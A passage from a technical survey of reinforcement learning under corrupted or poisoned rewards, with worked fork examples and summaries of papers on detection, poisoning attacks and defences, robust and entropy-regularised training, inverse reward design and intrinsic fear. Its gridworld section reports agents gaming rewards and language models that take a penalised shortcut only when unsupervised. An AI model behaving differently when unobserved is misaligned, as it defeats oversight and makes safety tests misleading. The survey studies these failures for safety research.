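| 0.9 | 1% | 0.891 |
| 0.5 | 0.2% | 0.499 |

The threshold with the best guaranteed return allows a hazard probability of 3.2%, about thirty times the share of corrupt states. A lower threshold would suit a designer who cares more about avoiding the hazard. These figures exclude exploration, during which the agent visits every state, including the hazards.

Quantilisation depends on having many good options, and a reach-avoid task may have few. At the fork with C = 5, a false reward of 0.05 per step makes waiting look worth 1, the long route 0.774 and the short route 0.38. An agent that chooses at random among options that look worth at least 0.7 waits half the time, so its goal probability is 0.5. Lowering the threshold to 0.3 raises the goal probability to 0.63, but the agent then sometimes takes the short route, which gives it a hazard probability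 of 0.033.

Everitt and colleagues compared Q-learning with quantilising agents in a small grid world. It had one corrupt tile, with an observed reward of 1 but a true reward of 0, and one, two or four goal tiles worth 0.9 each. After a million steps with four goal tiles, Q-learning averaged 0.92 in observed reward but 0.009 in true reward, because it stayed on the corrupt tile. Quantilising agents averaged between 0.67 and 0.77 in true reward. An even choice among the five tiles would give 0.72, so these averages are consistent with settling on the corrupt tile in about one run in five. With a single goal tile, the quantilising agents' true reward was 0.38 at a threshold of δ = 0.2 but only 0.05 at δ = 0.8, although the goal tile's reward of 0.9 is above both thresholds.

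Random exploration doesn't have the same effect as quantilising. If one action leads to a good state and many others lead to the same corrupt state, an agent that picks actions at random nearly always ends up in the corrupt one. A quantilising agent chooses at random between the two states, so it picks each half the time. Everitt and colleagues extend the method to tasks where the agent can't stay in one place, but that version requires estimating the value of every fixed policy, and they describe it as unsuitable for practical use. Its guarantee is also weak when the agent spends most of its time travelling, for example to a distant goal.

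### Detecting corrupt states

A designer who knows that similar states should have similar rewards can look for observed rewards that stand out. *Detecting Spiky Corruption in Markov Decision Processes* (Mancuso, Kisielewski and colleagues, 2019) assumes that the true rewards of two states never differ by more than a given distance between those states. It also assumes that corruption is "spiky", meaning that every corrupt state breaks this rule more severely than any uncorrupted state does.

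Their algorithm measures how badly each state's reading conflicts with the others and sorts the states from worst to best. It then marks states as corrupt in that order until it reaches one that doesn't conflict with any unmarked state. Under the two assumptions, it finds exactly the corrupt states. The agent replaces each corrupt reading with the lowest reward consistent with the uncorrupted states, given its distance from them. Mancuso and colleagues prove that the resulting policy is optimal for the true reward if some optimal policy avoids all corrupt states. They also give a regret bound for other cases, but it can be as large as the whole range of possible returns.

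Because the cautious replacement never exceeds the true reward, the agent's training return J is a lower bound on its true return. For an undiscounted reward of +1 at the goal and −C at the hazard, the earlier formula then needs no allowance for reward error, and the hazard probability is at most (1 − J)/(1 + C). The replacement protects the goal less, since the agent may undervalue a corrupt goal state and stay away from it.

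In tests on two 5×5 grids, some cells showed a reward of 11 when their true reward was 6. An agent trained with a standard algorithm on these readings earned an average true return of 48. With detection, it earned 64, the same as an agent trained on the true rewards, though it needed roughly twice as many episodes. This held even in the second grid, where the best route has to pass through a corrupt cell. The grids contain no hazards, so the tests measure only return.

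Hazards make the distance hard to choose. A correct penalty of −5 beside ordinary states with reward 0 is itself a spike, so the designer has to place the hazard at least 5 away from its neighbours, or the algorithm may mark the penalty as an error. By contrast, the false reward for waiting, at 0.04 per step, is large enough to keep the agent from the goal, but it conflicts with neighbouring readings only if the designer has set the distances between those states below 0.04.

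### Arbitrary errors at random times

Corruption at random times is easier to handle, because correct readings from the same state can outnumber the false ones. Maity and Mitra (2025), in *Corruption-Tolerant Asynchronous Q-Learning with Near-Optimal Rates*, study a sensor whose reading is replaced, with a fixed probability ε below one half, by any value an adversary chooses. This is more general than the random sign flips of the previous section, because the false values can be arbitrarily large. Their version of Q-learning estimates each action's reward with a trimmed mean, which limits the influence of extreme readings, and rejects estimates outside a range that narrows as data accumulate. After T samples, the error in the action values is of order 1/√T plus a term of order √ε. Maity and Mitra prove that no algorithm can avoid the second term.

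That term arises because corruption can imitate a rare hazard. Suppose one action's true reward is always 0, but corruption changes the observed reward to −L in a fraction ε of tries. Another action has a true reward of −L with probability ε and 0 otherwise. Both produce the same observed rewards, so no algorithm can tell them apart, yet their true average rewards differ by εL. If rewards have a standard deviation of about σ, L can be as large as σ/√ε, which makes the difference σ√ε.

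A hazard that occurs no more often than the corruption can therefore look exactly like a sensor fault. As with the majority vote in the previous section, a mean that trims a tenth of the readings from each end would discard every genuine penalty on the fork's short route, unless the hazard state has its own reward. Maity and Mitra's guarantee applies to action values, so it limits hazard entry only where the action gap is more than twice the remaining error.

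### The cost of forcing a policy

In reward poisoning, an attacker alters the training rewards so that the agent adopts a policy the attacker has chosen. *Policy Teaching via Environment Poisoning* (Rakhsha, Radanovic and colleagues, 2020) calculates how large the alterations must be to make that policy the best one by some margin. The calculation only needs to compare the chosen policy with those that differ from it in one state, which for 20 states and four actions means 60 comparisons instead of about a trillion.

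For each neighbour, they take the amount by which it beats the chosen policy, add the margin, and divide the sum by how often the neighbour visits the state where the two policies differ. They set any negative results to 0. The largest change to any single reward is then at most the largest of these numbers and at least α/2 times it, where α measures how much the next-state probabilities of different actions overlap.

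The amount of alteration needed to force a bad policy therefore depends on something very like the action gap. The corresponding gap at the fork is 0.014 for the short route at C = 1 and 0.394 at C = 5, so a larger penalty makes the hazardous route harder to force. If two actions lead to entirely different states, however, α is 0 and the lower bound guarantees nothing. Rakhsha and colleagues also prove that an attacker with no limit on the alterations can always succeed in the environments they study.

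Some environments resist an attacker who can alter rewards only by a limited total amount. In *When Can You Poison Rewards?*, Aguilar Escamilla, Hong and colleagues (2026) call an environment attackable for a given target policy if the attacker can make the agent follow that policy in almost all training episodes while the total alteration grows more slowly than the number of episodes. This is possible when the attacker can leave the target policy's rewards alone and make every alternative look worse. The agent then tries the alternatives less and less often, so the attacker has fewer rewards to alter.

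Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues study linear MDPs, in which each reward is a weighted sum of features of the state and action. Shared features can make it impossible for an attack to succeed with only small changes to the rewards. For example, if an alternative action's features are an average of those of two actions on the target path, its reward must be the same average of theirs, and the attacker can't lower it without altering rewards on that path as well. They give an optimisation problem whose solution ε* is positive exactly when the environment is attackable. Otherwise, the total change to rewards needed for a successful attack grows in proportion to the number of episodes, even against a standard algorithm with no defence.

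This result bears more directly on hazards than a bound on return does, because it concerns which actions the agent takes. If the target policy enters the hazard, a non-positive ε* means that an attacker can't force the agent into that policy with only small changes to the rewards. But the test covers one target policy at a time, and another policy that enters the same hazard may be attackable. For nonlinear environments, the researchers apply the test to a learned linear approximation. Its predictions matched their experiments, but they warn that the guarantee may not carry over to the original environment.

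### What defences against poisoning guarantee

*Defense Against Reward Poisoning Attacks in Reinforcement Learning* (Banihashem, Singla and Radanovic, 2021) proposes a defence that relies on the attacker changing the rewards as little as possible. After such an attack, some neighbours of the attacker's target policy have returns that are lower than the target's by exactly the margin the attacker chose. The defender looks for these near-ties, works out which true rewards could have led to them, and picks the policy with the best worst-case return over that set. Choosing a policy for a set of possible rewards is a more general method, applied here to a set inferred from the attack.

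The paper's main theorem guarantees that the defended policy's true return is at least as high as its return under the poisoned rewards, which the defender can calculate, but the true return of the attacker's target policy can be arbitrarily low. In a navigation task with nine states, the undefended agent scored −0.26 in true reward, compared with 0.45 for the best possible policy. The defence improved the score substantially as long as the defender didn't underestimate the attacker's margin.

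If the defender underestimates the margin, the defence fails completely and returns the attacker's policy. If the defender assumes too large a margin and nobody has attacked, the agent may give up the best policy unnecessarily. Random noise added after the attack also weakens the defence, because it makes the near-ties harder to detect.

Banihashem et al. and Rakhsha et al. both assume that every policy visits every state in the long run. Under that assumption, every policy eventually enters every hazard, and policies differ only in how often they do. The papers' theorems therefore concern return and can't guarantee that an agent never enters a hazard.

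Liu, Cullen and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-level Certified Defense Against Poisoning Attacks in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, make no assumption about the attacker's aim. They consider agents that learn from a fixed dataset in which an attacker may have changed up to r records. Their method uses a technique called differential privacy, which adds random noise during training to limit the influence of any small group of records. After r records are changed, the probability of any training outcome is at most k times its original value, plus a small constant δ.

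They derive two certificates from this. The first states that if returns lie between 0 and b, and clean data would give an expected return of J, then poisoned data give an expected return of at least (J − bδ)/k. The second guarantees that, with high probability, the agent takes the same action in a given state as it would have after clean training. In their experiments, the method guaranteed at least half of the clean performance with up to 7% of the data poisoned, compared with 0.008% for an earlier method.

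The same inequality also bounds the probability of entering a hazard, because it applies to any bounded quantity that depends only on the trained policy. If clean training gives an expected hazard probability of H, poisoned training gives at most kH + δ. With k = 2, the value at which the guaranteed return is about half, a hazard probability of 0.001 can rise to 0.002 + δ. For rare hazards, δ must therefore be much smaller than H for the bound to be useful. The bound is relative to clean training, so it offers no protection if the original rewards were already wrong.

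The certificate for single states is useful where one decision matters most, such as the choice at the fork. On a longer route, the agent must choose correctly in many states, and the failure probabilities can add up.

### Boats, supervisors and lava

The theorems describe worst cases, but agents also find reward errors that nobody introduced deliberately. The boat-racing example mentioned earlier comes from OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016). Players of the game, CoastRunners, score by hitting targets along the course. The agent went in circles, knocking over the same three targets each time they reappeared. It caught fire and crashed into other boats, yet it scored on average 20% more than human players. Like the false reward for waiting at the fork, each target was worth little, but the agent could collect it repeatedly.

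*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) turned this and similar failures into small grid worlds with an observed reward and a hidden score. The two differ in specification tasks, which therefore contain a reward perturbation. In robustness tasks they are identical, and the difficulty comes from something else, such as a layout that changes after training.

In Absent Supervisor, a specification task, the shortest path to the goal crosses a tile with a penalty of 30. A supervisor is present in half of the episodes, and the agent can see whether it is in one of them. Crossing the tile lowers the observed reward only when the supervisor is present, but it always lowers the hidden score. An agent that maximises the observed reward crosses the tile in every unsupervised episode. If it couldn't tell whether it was supervised, it would expect a penalty of 15 for crossing and would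 avoid the tile as long as the detour took fewer than 15 extra steps.

Leike and colleagues trained two neural-network agents, A2C and Rainbow, for a million steps in each environment. Both learned to maximise the observed reward quite well but did poorly on the hidden score in the specification tasks. The researchers discarded the worst quarter of the training runs to reduce variance, so the averages are a poor guide to how often training fails.

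Çağatan and Zhao tested language models on text versions of these environments. The four models were GPT-4.1-mini, GPT-5-mini and two versions of Qwen3-235B, one of which reasons at length before acting. Each model played 100 episodes of up to 50 steps in each of nine environments, without training on them. The table gives average scores for two of the models.

| Environment | Kind of task | GPT-5-mini: observed / hidden | Qwen3 Thinking: observed / hidden | Best hidden score, roughly |
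|---|---|---|---|---|
| Absent Supervisor | Specification | 28.1 / 13.4 | 25.8 / 12.3 | 40 |
| Boat Race | Specification | 9.4 / 12.7 | 24.1 / 48.4 | 45 |
| Tomato Watering | Specification | 13.3 / 3.4 | 7.8 / 3.8 | 15 |
| Island Navigation | Robustness | 46.0 | 45.5 | 45 |
| Distributional Shift | Robustness | −34.1 | −6.5 | 40 |

These scores are average returns, but in Absent Supervisor we can also use them to estimate how often the models crossed the tile. The original penalty was 30, so if a model crossed the tile in every episode, half of the penalties would go unobserved and the two scores would differ by 15. The difference for the four models was between 13.5 and 17.1, or about one unobserved penalty per unsupervised episode. If the tile is the hazard, the hazard probability without supervision was close to 1, even though the models usually reached the goal.

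Boat Race is weaker evidence that models exploit faulty rewards. The agent earns 3 points each time it enters an arrow tile in the right direction, so stepping back and forth over one tile earns as much as completing laps. GPT-5-mini fell into such a loop, but it earned less observed reward than the Qwen model that completed laps, so its behaviour looks more like a failure to understand the task than a successful exploit. Telling the other Qwen model to complete laps raised its hidden score from −9.1 to 22.0. A good score can also be accidental. In a task about accepting shutdown, the reasoning version of Qwen scored 41.3 because it mistook the shutdown tile for an object to collect.

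The robustness tasks show that a correct reward doesn't ensure safety either. In Distributional Shift, the agent has to cross a lava lake by a bridge. The Qwen model without extended reasoning averaged −54.7 on this task. Fifty steps of wandering would lose the agent only 50 points, so at least some episodes must have ended in the lava.

### Training on the wrong reward

Çağatan and Zhao also trained four smaller Qwen2.5 models, with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, on the observed reward in four of the environments. Before training, these models scored near the bottom and showed no comparable gap between observed and hidden scores. In Absent Supervisor, two of the three runs of the 7-billion-parameter model ended with an observed score of about 25 and a hidden score of about 10. The 14-billion-parameter model reached about 40 observed and 25 hidden, although its training stopped before fully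 converging.

The larger model's scores suggest a more troubling policy, in which it takes the safe path only when the supervisor is present. A model that always crosses the tile can't have a hidden score above 20, since it earns 50 for the goal and loses 30. This model scored higher, so it must have avoided the tile in some episodes. The difference of 15 implies that it crossed in nearly all the unsupervised ones. This policy halves the hazard probability, but a test with the supervisor present would show no hazard.

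In Boat Race, the 7- and 14-billion-parameter models ended up stepping back and forth, with an observed score of about 22 and a hidden score near 0. In Distributional Shift, where the reward is correct, training succeeded at every model size.

Island Navigation also has a correct reward, but the smaller models learned to walk into the water. The agent loses a point per step and entering the water ends the episode, so entering it early scored better than wandering for a long time without reaching the goal. The 7-billion-parameter model also learned to walk into the water. The 14-billion-parameter model learned to reach the goal in one run, but not in others.

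Çağatan and Zhao attribute these failures to poor exploration, because the models find a rewarding strategy immediately and never try the safe one. They tried giving credit for individual steps, prompting the models to explore, showing them a longer history and rewarding randomness in their outputs, but none of these solved the problem. Poor exploration is a convincing explanation for the failure in Island Navigation, where the safe policy earns far more than the one the models learned. It can't fully explain the failure in Absent Supervisor, where crossing the tile when unsupervised is the best policy for the observed reward, so even an agent that explored perfectly would do it.

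## Training for a whole set of possible rewards

A designer who can't measure or correct the errors in a reward may still be able to say which rewards could be the true one. In reward-robust training, these candidates form an uncertainty set, and the agent looks for the policy whose worst return over the set is highest. Researchers call this a max-min objective and often describe it as a game in which an imaginary adversary sees the policy, then picks the reward that gives that policy the lowest return.

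In the fork example, suppose the designer knows only that the penalty C lies between 0.5 and 5. If the agent trains on C = 0.5, the short route is worth 0.81 and the long one 0.77, so it takes the short route and enters the hazard in 10% of episodes. But the short route is worth only 0.38 in its worst case, C = 5, while the long route is worth 0.77 for every C. An agent trained with the max-min rule therefore takes the long route and never enters the hazard.

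A worst-case return also limits the two probabilities. Suppose the reward is undiscounted, with +1 for the goal and −C for the hazard, and a policy's return is at least v for every penalty up to C_max. The same algebra as before then gives

H ≤ (1 − v) / (1 + C_max) and G ≥ v

With v = 0.9 and C_max = 5, the hazard probability is at most 0.017. This bound holds for any true penalty, because the probabilities of reaching the goal and the hazard depend on the policy and the environment, not on the reward.

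A wide set can make the agent too cautious. If the long route closes and the set includes penalties up to 12, the short route's worst-case value is −0.285, so the agent waits forever. It waits even if the true penalty is 0.5, which makes the short route worth 0.81.

### Sets that favour the hazardous route

A designer with no particular error in mind may train for the possibility that every reward is wrong by up to ε in either direction. For any policy, the worst reward in this set is ε lower at every step, so robust training has the same effect as a constant offset of −ε. At the fork with C = 1, an ε of 0.005 is enough to make the agent take the short route, even if the training reward was correct.

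The worst case also depends on constants that don't affect ordinary training. Suppose a set contains two rewards, with C = 0.5 and C = 5, and the second adds a bonus of 1 to the agent's first step, whatever the agent does. The bonus doesn't change the ranking of policies under either reward. But the short route is now worth 0.81 under the first reward and 1.38 under the second, while the long route is worth 0.77 and 1.77. The short route now has the better worst case, so the agent takes it. The rewards in a set therefore need a common reference point, such as a value of 0 for waiting.

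### Why entropy acts like an adversary

Solving the max-min problem directly can take a lot of computation, because the agent has to find a new worst reward each time its policy changes. For some sets of rewards, maximum-entropy reinforcement learning gives the same answer and is much simpler. It adds a bonus for randomness to the return, equal to the policy's entropy times a number α called the temperature. The entropy is −Σ π(a) log π(a), where π(a) is the probability of action a. It is 0 when the agent always takes the same action and about 1.1 when it chooses evenly among three.

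Eysenbach and Levine (2021), in *Maximum Entropy RL (Provably) Solves Some Robust RL Problems*, prove that this objective equals the worst return over a certain set of rewards. The argument is easiest to follow for a single choice between actions with values Q(a). Suppose an adversary lowers each value by an amount u(a), which may be negative, within a budget b:

α log Σ exp(u(a)/α) ≤ b

The exponential makes large cuts expensive, so no action can lose more than b.

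1. The agent's expected loss is Σ π(a)u(a), and the adversary wants to make it as large as possible.
2. Write u(a) as b + α log q(a). The budget then only requires the numbers q(a) to add up to at most 1, as probabilities do.
3. The loss becomes b + α Σ π(a) log q(a). By a standard inequality, this is largest when q(a) = π(a).
4. Subtracting this loss from the ordinary return gives the worst return, Σ π(a)Q(a) − α Σ π(a) log π(a) − b.

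The worst-case return is the ordinary return plus the entropy bonus, minus a constant. The constant is the same for every policy, so the policy with the best worst case is also the one that maximises return plus entropy. In the worst case, the reward falls most for the actions the agent chooses most often, so an agent that spreads its choices across actions loses less.

In Eysenbach and Levine's theorem, the adversary's budget applies to the total change over a whole episode, averaged over the states the policy visits, so the adversary can make large changes in a few states.

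The set comes from the mathematics of entropy, not from what the designer knows about the penalty. Suppose the agent at the fork trains with C = 0.5 and α = 0.1, but the true penalty is 5. The short route's value is then 0.43 too high, an error that a budget of b = 0.43 just covers. The theorem guarantees a true return of at least 0.43. The agent's actual return is 0.54, but it takes the short route 58% of the time and enters the hazard in 5.8% of episodes, compared with 10% under ordinary training and 0% under the max-min rule applied to C itself.

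### Entropy removes the jump but adds slips

Without entropy, an arbitrarily small reward error near a tie can switch the agent from one route to the other. Xu proves that entropy prevents this. If no reward changes by more than ε, the probability of any set of actions in a given state changes by at most

ε / [2α(1 − γ)]

The proof has two steps. First, the action values, including the entropy bonus, change by at most ε/(1 − γ), for the same reason as in ordinary training. Second, the best policy follows the softmax rule, choosing each action with probability proportional to exp(Q(a)/α), so its probabilities change by at most 1/(2α) times the change in the values.

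This result is unusual because it limits how much the agent's behaviour can change, so it applies directly to hazards. In an episode with at most T decisions, the probabilities of reaching the goal and of entering the hazard each change by at most T times the limit for one decision. But these changes are measured from the entropy-trained policy for the correct reward, which already enters the hazard sometimes. The table gives that policy's probabilities at the fork with γ = 0.95, and the last column gives Xu's limit for a reward error of 0.001.

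| Temperature α | Hazard, C = 1 | Goal, C = 1 | Hazard, C = 5 | Goal, C = 5 | Largest change in the choice of action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.020 | 0.980 | almost 0 | almost 1 | 1 (no limit) |
| 0.1 | 0.047 | 0.953 | 0.0019 | 0.998 | 0.1 |
| 0.5 | 0.045 | 0.858 | 0.027 | 0.845 | 0.02 |
| 1 | 0.040 | 0.771 | 0.032 | 0.752 | 0.01 |

Ordinary training on the correct reward would give a hazard probability of 0 and a goal probability of 1 in every row. A higher temperature makes the policy more stable but more likely to miss the goal, because the agent waits more often. At C = 5, the agent also enters the hazard more often. A larger penalty helps a lot at low temperatures, since the softmax rule depends on the action gap divided by α.

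A hazard probability of 0.0019 per decision also adds up over a long episode, reaching about 17% over 100 decisions. An engineer can avoid this by having the trained agent always take its most probable action, but then the sudden jump returns.

Entropy training adapts the policy's randomness to the situation. In one of Eysenbach and Levine's experiments, an agent crossed a plane from the top left to the bottom right and received a large penalty for entering certain regions. The entropy-trained policy was nearly deterministic beside those regions and more random later on. When the experimenters added a new obstacle, this policy often found a way around it, whereas a conventionally trained policy always hit it. Adding the same amount of noise everywhere helped the conventional policy get past the obstacle, but also made it enter the penalized regions.

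Another of their tests measured how often a simulated robot reached its goal of inserting a peg into a hole. The experimenters searched for the most harmful way to move the hole. Both policies succeeded almost every time when the hole moved slightly. When it moved 1.5 or 2 centimetres, only the entropy-trained policy still succeeded, and neither policy succeeded when it moved farther.

Their direct test of reward robustness is less informative. On four simulated control tasks, entropy training and ordinary training both reached high returns, but only entropy training scored well on the worst-case reward. That reward is the original one minus log π(a), so its average is the objective that entropy training maximises. The test therefore confirms the algebra but doesn't show how well the policy performs under realistic reward errors.

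### Staying close to a reference policy

Other penalties on the policy correspond to other sets of rewards. A common penalty, especially for language models, is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how much the agent's action probabilities differ from those of a reference policy. The derivation is the same, except that the budget weights each action by its probability under the reference policy. In the worst case, the reward then falls most for the actions that the agent chooses much more often than the reference policy does.

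A safe reference policy can protect the agent better than entropy can. Suppose this policy takes the long route 98% of the time and each of the other options 1% of the time. When the agent at the fork is trained on C = 0.5 with α = 0.1, it enters the hazard in 0.14% of episodes with this reference policy and in 5.8% with entropy. A reference policy that favours the short route would have the opposite effect.

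*Behavior-Discriminative Reward Shaping for Reward-Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Summa and colleagues, 2026) reviews related results. Derman and colleagues proved that penalties on the policy solve particular robust problems with uncertain rewards, and Husain and colleagues extended this result to a broad family of penalties. Ashlag and colleagues studied a bonus for spreading visits across states rather than spreading choices across actions, which protects better against errors that affect a whole region. This may suit hazards, since a faulty sensor often misreads several neighbouring places.

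### Removing rewards that differ only by shaping

An uncertainty set usually contains many rewards that differ only by potential-based shaping and therefore rank all policies the same way. Liu and colleagues argue that an adversary wastes effort on these equivalent rewards. In theory it gains nothing by moving between them, but it estimates returns from a limited number of episodes, and noise in those estimates makes it drift among them.

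To fix this, they keep one representative of each group of equivalent rewards, and they prove that every policy's worst return is the same as over the full set. If the potential is 0 at the starting state, shaping doesn't change any policy's return, so a policy gets the same return under each reward as under that reward's representative.

The condition on the starting state matters, as one of their illustrations shows. Two actions lead to the same state, and the reward for each may be anywhere between 0 and 1, so the worst case for both is 0. One way to pick representatives is to subtract the second action's reward from both. The first action's worst case is then −1 and the second's is still 0, so the tie has become a preference for the second action, which is the reference-point problem again.

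For large tasks, the algorithm repeats four steps:

1. Collect a batch of episodes with the current policy.
2. Train a neural network to find the potential whose removal makes the reward smallest, by the same measure that defines the uncertainty set.
3. Subtract that shaping term from the rewards in the batch.
4. Update the policy with PPO, using the adjusted rewards and an entropy or KL term.

By the theorem, the adjusted reward gives every policy the same return as the original. The exact objective is therefore the same as in ordinary entropy or KL training, so any improvement must come from easier optimisation. The convergence proof also relies on strong convexity, which neural networks don't have.

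Liu and colleagues first tested the idea in a small grid world with a goal and no hazards, where they could run the adversary directly. Training with the representatives reached a substantially higher worst-case return than training without them, in which a persistent share of the adversary's changes had no effect on the ranking of policies.

They then compared the algorithm with standard entropy and KL training on five simulated robots, two Atari games and a task in which a robot hand turns a pen. The algorithm scored higher on all eight tasks when rewards were unperturbed. The average gain was 17.6% with entropy and 39.0% with KL, though these averages mix scores on very different scales. Training took roughly 10% to 25% longer.

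In the perturbation tests, the experimenters trained four walking or running robots with a random bonus added to every reward of 0 or below, which rewarded them for moving backwards. The fifth robot, Reacher, has an arm that must touch a target. The experimenters did not change its training, but moved the target by 0.1 afterwards. The next table gives average returns on the true reward. For the four robots trained with a bonus, the bonus averaged 3.

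| Task | Entropy, standard | Entropy, shaping removed | KL, standard | KL, shaping removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 1,187 | 2,288 | 1,519 | 2,638 |
| Walker2d | −260 | −188 | 525 | 734 |
| HalfCheetah | −314 | −138 | −129 | −110 |
| Humanoid | 379 | 446 | 326 | 366 |
| Reacher, target moved | −6.05 | −5.85 | −6.33 | −5.94 |

The gains for Hopper are large, but the Walker2d score fell from 3,386 with entropy and correct rewards to −188 even with shaping removed. Negative scores like this suggest that the robot had stopped making useful forward progress, so the new method mostly made a failure less severe.

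Reacher is the most relevant of these tests to reaching a goal, but it shows no clear benefit. The 95% confidence intervals with entropy, −6.05 ± 2.22 and −5.85 ± 0.90, overlap, and so do the KL results. The test also measured return instead of how often the arm reached the target.

The experiments support the explanation that the learned shaping term matters. As Liu and colleagues gradually added it back for Walker2d, the return fell steadily from −188 to −260. An untrained, random potential gave −226, with a wide margin of error.

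### Treating the written reward as evidence

The methods so far need someone to choose the set of possible rewards. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) infers it from the reward the designer wrote and the environment the designer had in mind. In the paper's example, a robot's designer expects only grass and dirt paths and doesn't think about lava. The written reward is therefore evidence of what the designer wants on grass and dirt, but not on lava.

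They assume that a designer is more likely to write a reward if it produces behaviour in the training environment that is good by the true reward:

P(written reward | true reward) ∝ exp(β × true return of the resulting behaviour)

β measures how good the designer is at writing rewards. Bayes' rule uses it to calculate the probability of each possible true reward, given the written one. Two candidate rewards that score all behaviour in the training environment alike fit the evidence equally well, even if they assign very different values to lava.

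At the fork, this means a written penalty must be interpreted according to where the designer tested it. Suppose the true penalty is equally likely to be 0.5 or 5, and the designer wrote 0.5. If the training environment had no hazard, the penalty never affected the agent's behaviour, so 5 is still as likely as 0.5. If it had the hazard, the written reward made the agent take the short route, which a designer with a true penalty of 5 would probably have noticed and corrected. In that case, with β = 10 and an agent that always takes the best route, the probability that the true penalty is 5 falls to about 3%.

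The agent then has to plan cautiously. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues draw a sample of possible rewards and choose the path with the best worst case. Maximising the expected reward would amount to using the average of the possible rewards, which ignores how uncertain they are. In a preliminary comparison, taking the worst reward separately at each step worked better than using one worst reward for the whole path. When the worst is taken at each step, a single sampled reward that penalises lava is enough to make the agent avoid it, whereas one reward for the whole path has to be the worst for every kind of terrain at once.

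The main test measured the share of runs in which the robot touched lava, which is close to the hazard probability. The training maps were 70% dirt and 30% grass, and the test maps were 5% lava. In the simplest version, the robot could recognise lava but had no information about its reward. In the harder versions, it received 50 numbers describing each square and had no built-in lava detector. The cautious robot entered lava less often than one that took the written reward literally. Both did worse when a classifier first labelled each square as dirt, grass or target. The literal robot did worse because the classifier could label a lava square as a target. The cautious robot did worse because it inferred the possible rewards from behaviour planned with the labels, which are a non-linear transformation of the original numbers, and this made the inference harder.

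The test didn't count how often the robot reached its target, so a robot that never moved would get a perfect score. This is a real risk because the result again depends on a reference point. If the starting state has the same value under every possible reward, a very uncertain robot tends to stay where it is. Comparing each path with typical behaviour from training worked best in the experiments, probably because the test maps were similar to the training maps.

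Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that the robot also avoids good surprises, such as a pot of gold. The method works only if the prior includes something close to the true reward, and it assumes that designers make random errors rather than systematic ones. The experiments used artificial rewards rather than ones written by real designers.

They expected the key improvement to come from asking the designer follow-up questions, and later work did this. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) asks the designer to compare possible rewards, and no longer requires the true reward to be a weighted sum of features. *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (2023) repeats the questions as the agent meets new environments, and in the meantime has the agent prefer actions whose reward varies little across the sampled possible rewards. Questions reduce the need for caution, because the agent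 can learn that gold is good and lava is bad without touching either.

### Hazards that worst-case training permits

A robust guarantee covers only the rewards in the set. Suppose the long route closes and the designer's set includes penalties up to 5. The short route's worst-case value over that set is 0.38, so the agent takes it instead of waiting. If the true penalty is 10, the agent should have waited.

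Training on a set of rewards doesn't protect the agent from a hazard that no reward in the set penalises. If the set varies the goal's reward between 0.8 and 1.2 but always gives 0 for the hazard, the short route's worst value is 0.68 and the long route's is 0.62, so the agent takes the short route. Making the range for the goal wider or narrower doesn't help.

Even when every reward in the set penalises the hazard, the policy with the best worst-case return may enter it often. Suppose the agent can wait or choose between two doors, one leading to the goal and the other to the hazard, and the set contains a reward for each arrangement. If the goal gives 1, the hazard gives −0.5, waiting gives 0 and there is no discounting, choosing a door at random has an expected return of 0.25 under either reward, which is better than waiting. The policy with the best worst-case return therefore enters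 the hazard half the time. If the penalty exceeds 1, the agent waits.

One response is to add a hazard limit to the max-min problem. *Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) lets the uncertain objective be any suitable function of how often the policy visits each state and action. Reward-robust training and training under constraints are both special cases. For a hazard limit h, the adversary can choose any C from 0 to C_max, and the agent maximises the lowest value of G − C(H − h). The adversary does best with C = 0 if H is within the limit, and with C = C_max otherwise.

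This enforces the limit only if C_max is large enough. With the long route closed, no discounting and h = 0.05, the agent still takes the short route every time when C_max is 5, and its hazard probability is 0.1. When C_max is 12, it takes the short route half the time and waits otherwise, so its hazard probability is exactly 0.05 and its goal probability is 0.45.

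## Enforcing hazard avoidance separately from the reward

A designer who doesn't trust the reward can give the agent a second source of information about hazards. The weakest form is a learned penalty, which the agent still weighs against its reward. The strongest is a shield, which blocks dangerous actions whatever the reward is.

### A learned fear of the hazard

Even a correct penalty can stop working during training. A deep Q-network, which estimates action values with a neural network, learns from a memory of recent experience. Once the agent avoids the hazard, episodes that ended there drop out of this memory, and the network can forget them. Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues (2016), in *Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear*, demonstrate this with a game in which a player earns more reward for standing higher on a hill but falls off if it goes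 too far. The agent soon learned to stay away from the edge, but after more training it always walked towards it.

Their remedy, intrinsic fear, trains a second network to estimate F(s), the probability that state s leads to a catastrophe within a few steps:

1. After each catastrophe, the algorithm stores the last few states before it in a danger memory and the earlier states of the episode in a safe memory.
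2. It trains the fear model on equal numbers of states from the two memories, so danger states stay in the training data however rare they become.
3. In each Q-learning update, it subtracts λF(next state), where λ is a fixed fear factor.

The designer only has to recognise a catastrophe after it has happened. The published algorithm also subtracts the full penalty λ at every final state, which suits games that end in failure. In a reach-avoid task, the designer has to exempt the goal, or the algorithm will penalise the agent for reaching it.

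The fear penalty changes what the agent maximises, but Lipton and colleagues prove a limit on how much of the original reward this can lose. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the best policy for the original reward is in danger states at most a fraction ε of the time. Then the best policy with the penalty gets at most λε less original reward per step on average. This holds because the original best policy incurs an average penalty of at most λε per step, the new policy does at least as well when penalties are counted, and removing the penalties can only raise the new policy's return.

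If some policy never enters danger states, similar reasoning limits how much time the best fear-trained policy spends in them. The safe policy incurs no penalty and averages a reward of at least 0. The best fear-trained policy does at least as well after penalties, and its reward before penalties is at most 1, so it spends at most 1/λ of its time in danger. This holds for any reward error that keeps rewards between 0 and 1. The limit is 2.5% for λ = 40, the value used on the hill, but for λ = 0.5, the value used for Atari games, 1/λ is 200% and sets no limit.

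The experiments fit this pattern. On the hill, all agents with intrinsic fear stopped falling within 14 runs. In the Atari game Seaquest, they earned much more reward than standard agents but lost lives about as often. Lipton and colleagues suggest that the agent may have found a way of playing in which the points gained are worth the lives lost. In Asteroids, by contrast, the agents earned more reward and had fewer catastrophes.

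Fear also has to extend far enough back from a failure. In CartPole, some agents that feared only the last five moves before a failure kept failing, because by then they could no longer correct the cart. But at the fork, fear that extended two moves back would mark the fork itself as dangerous, even though every safe trip starts there.

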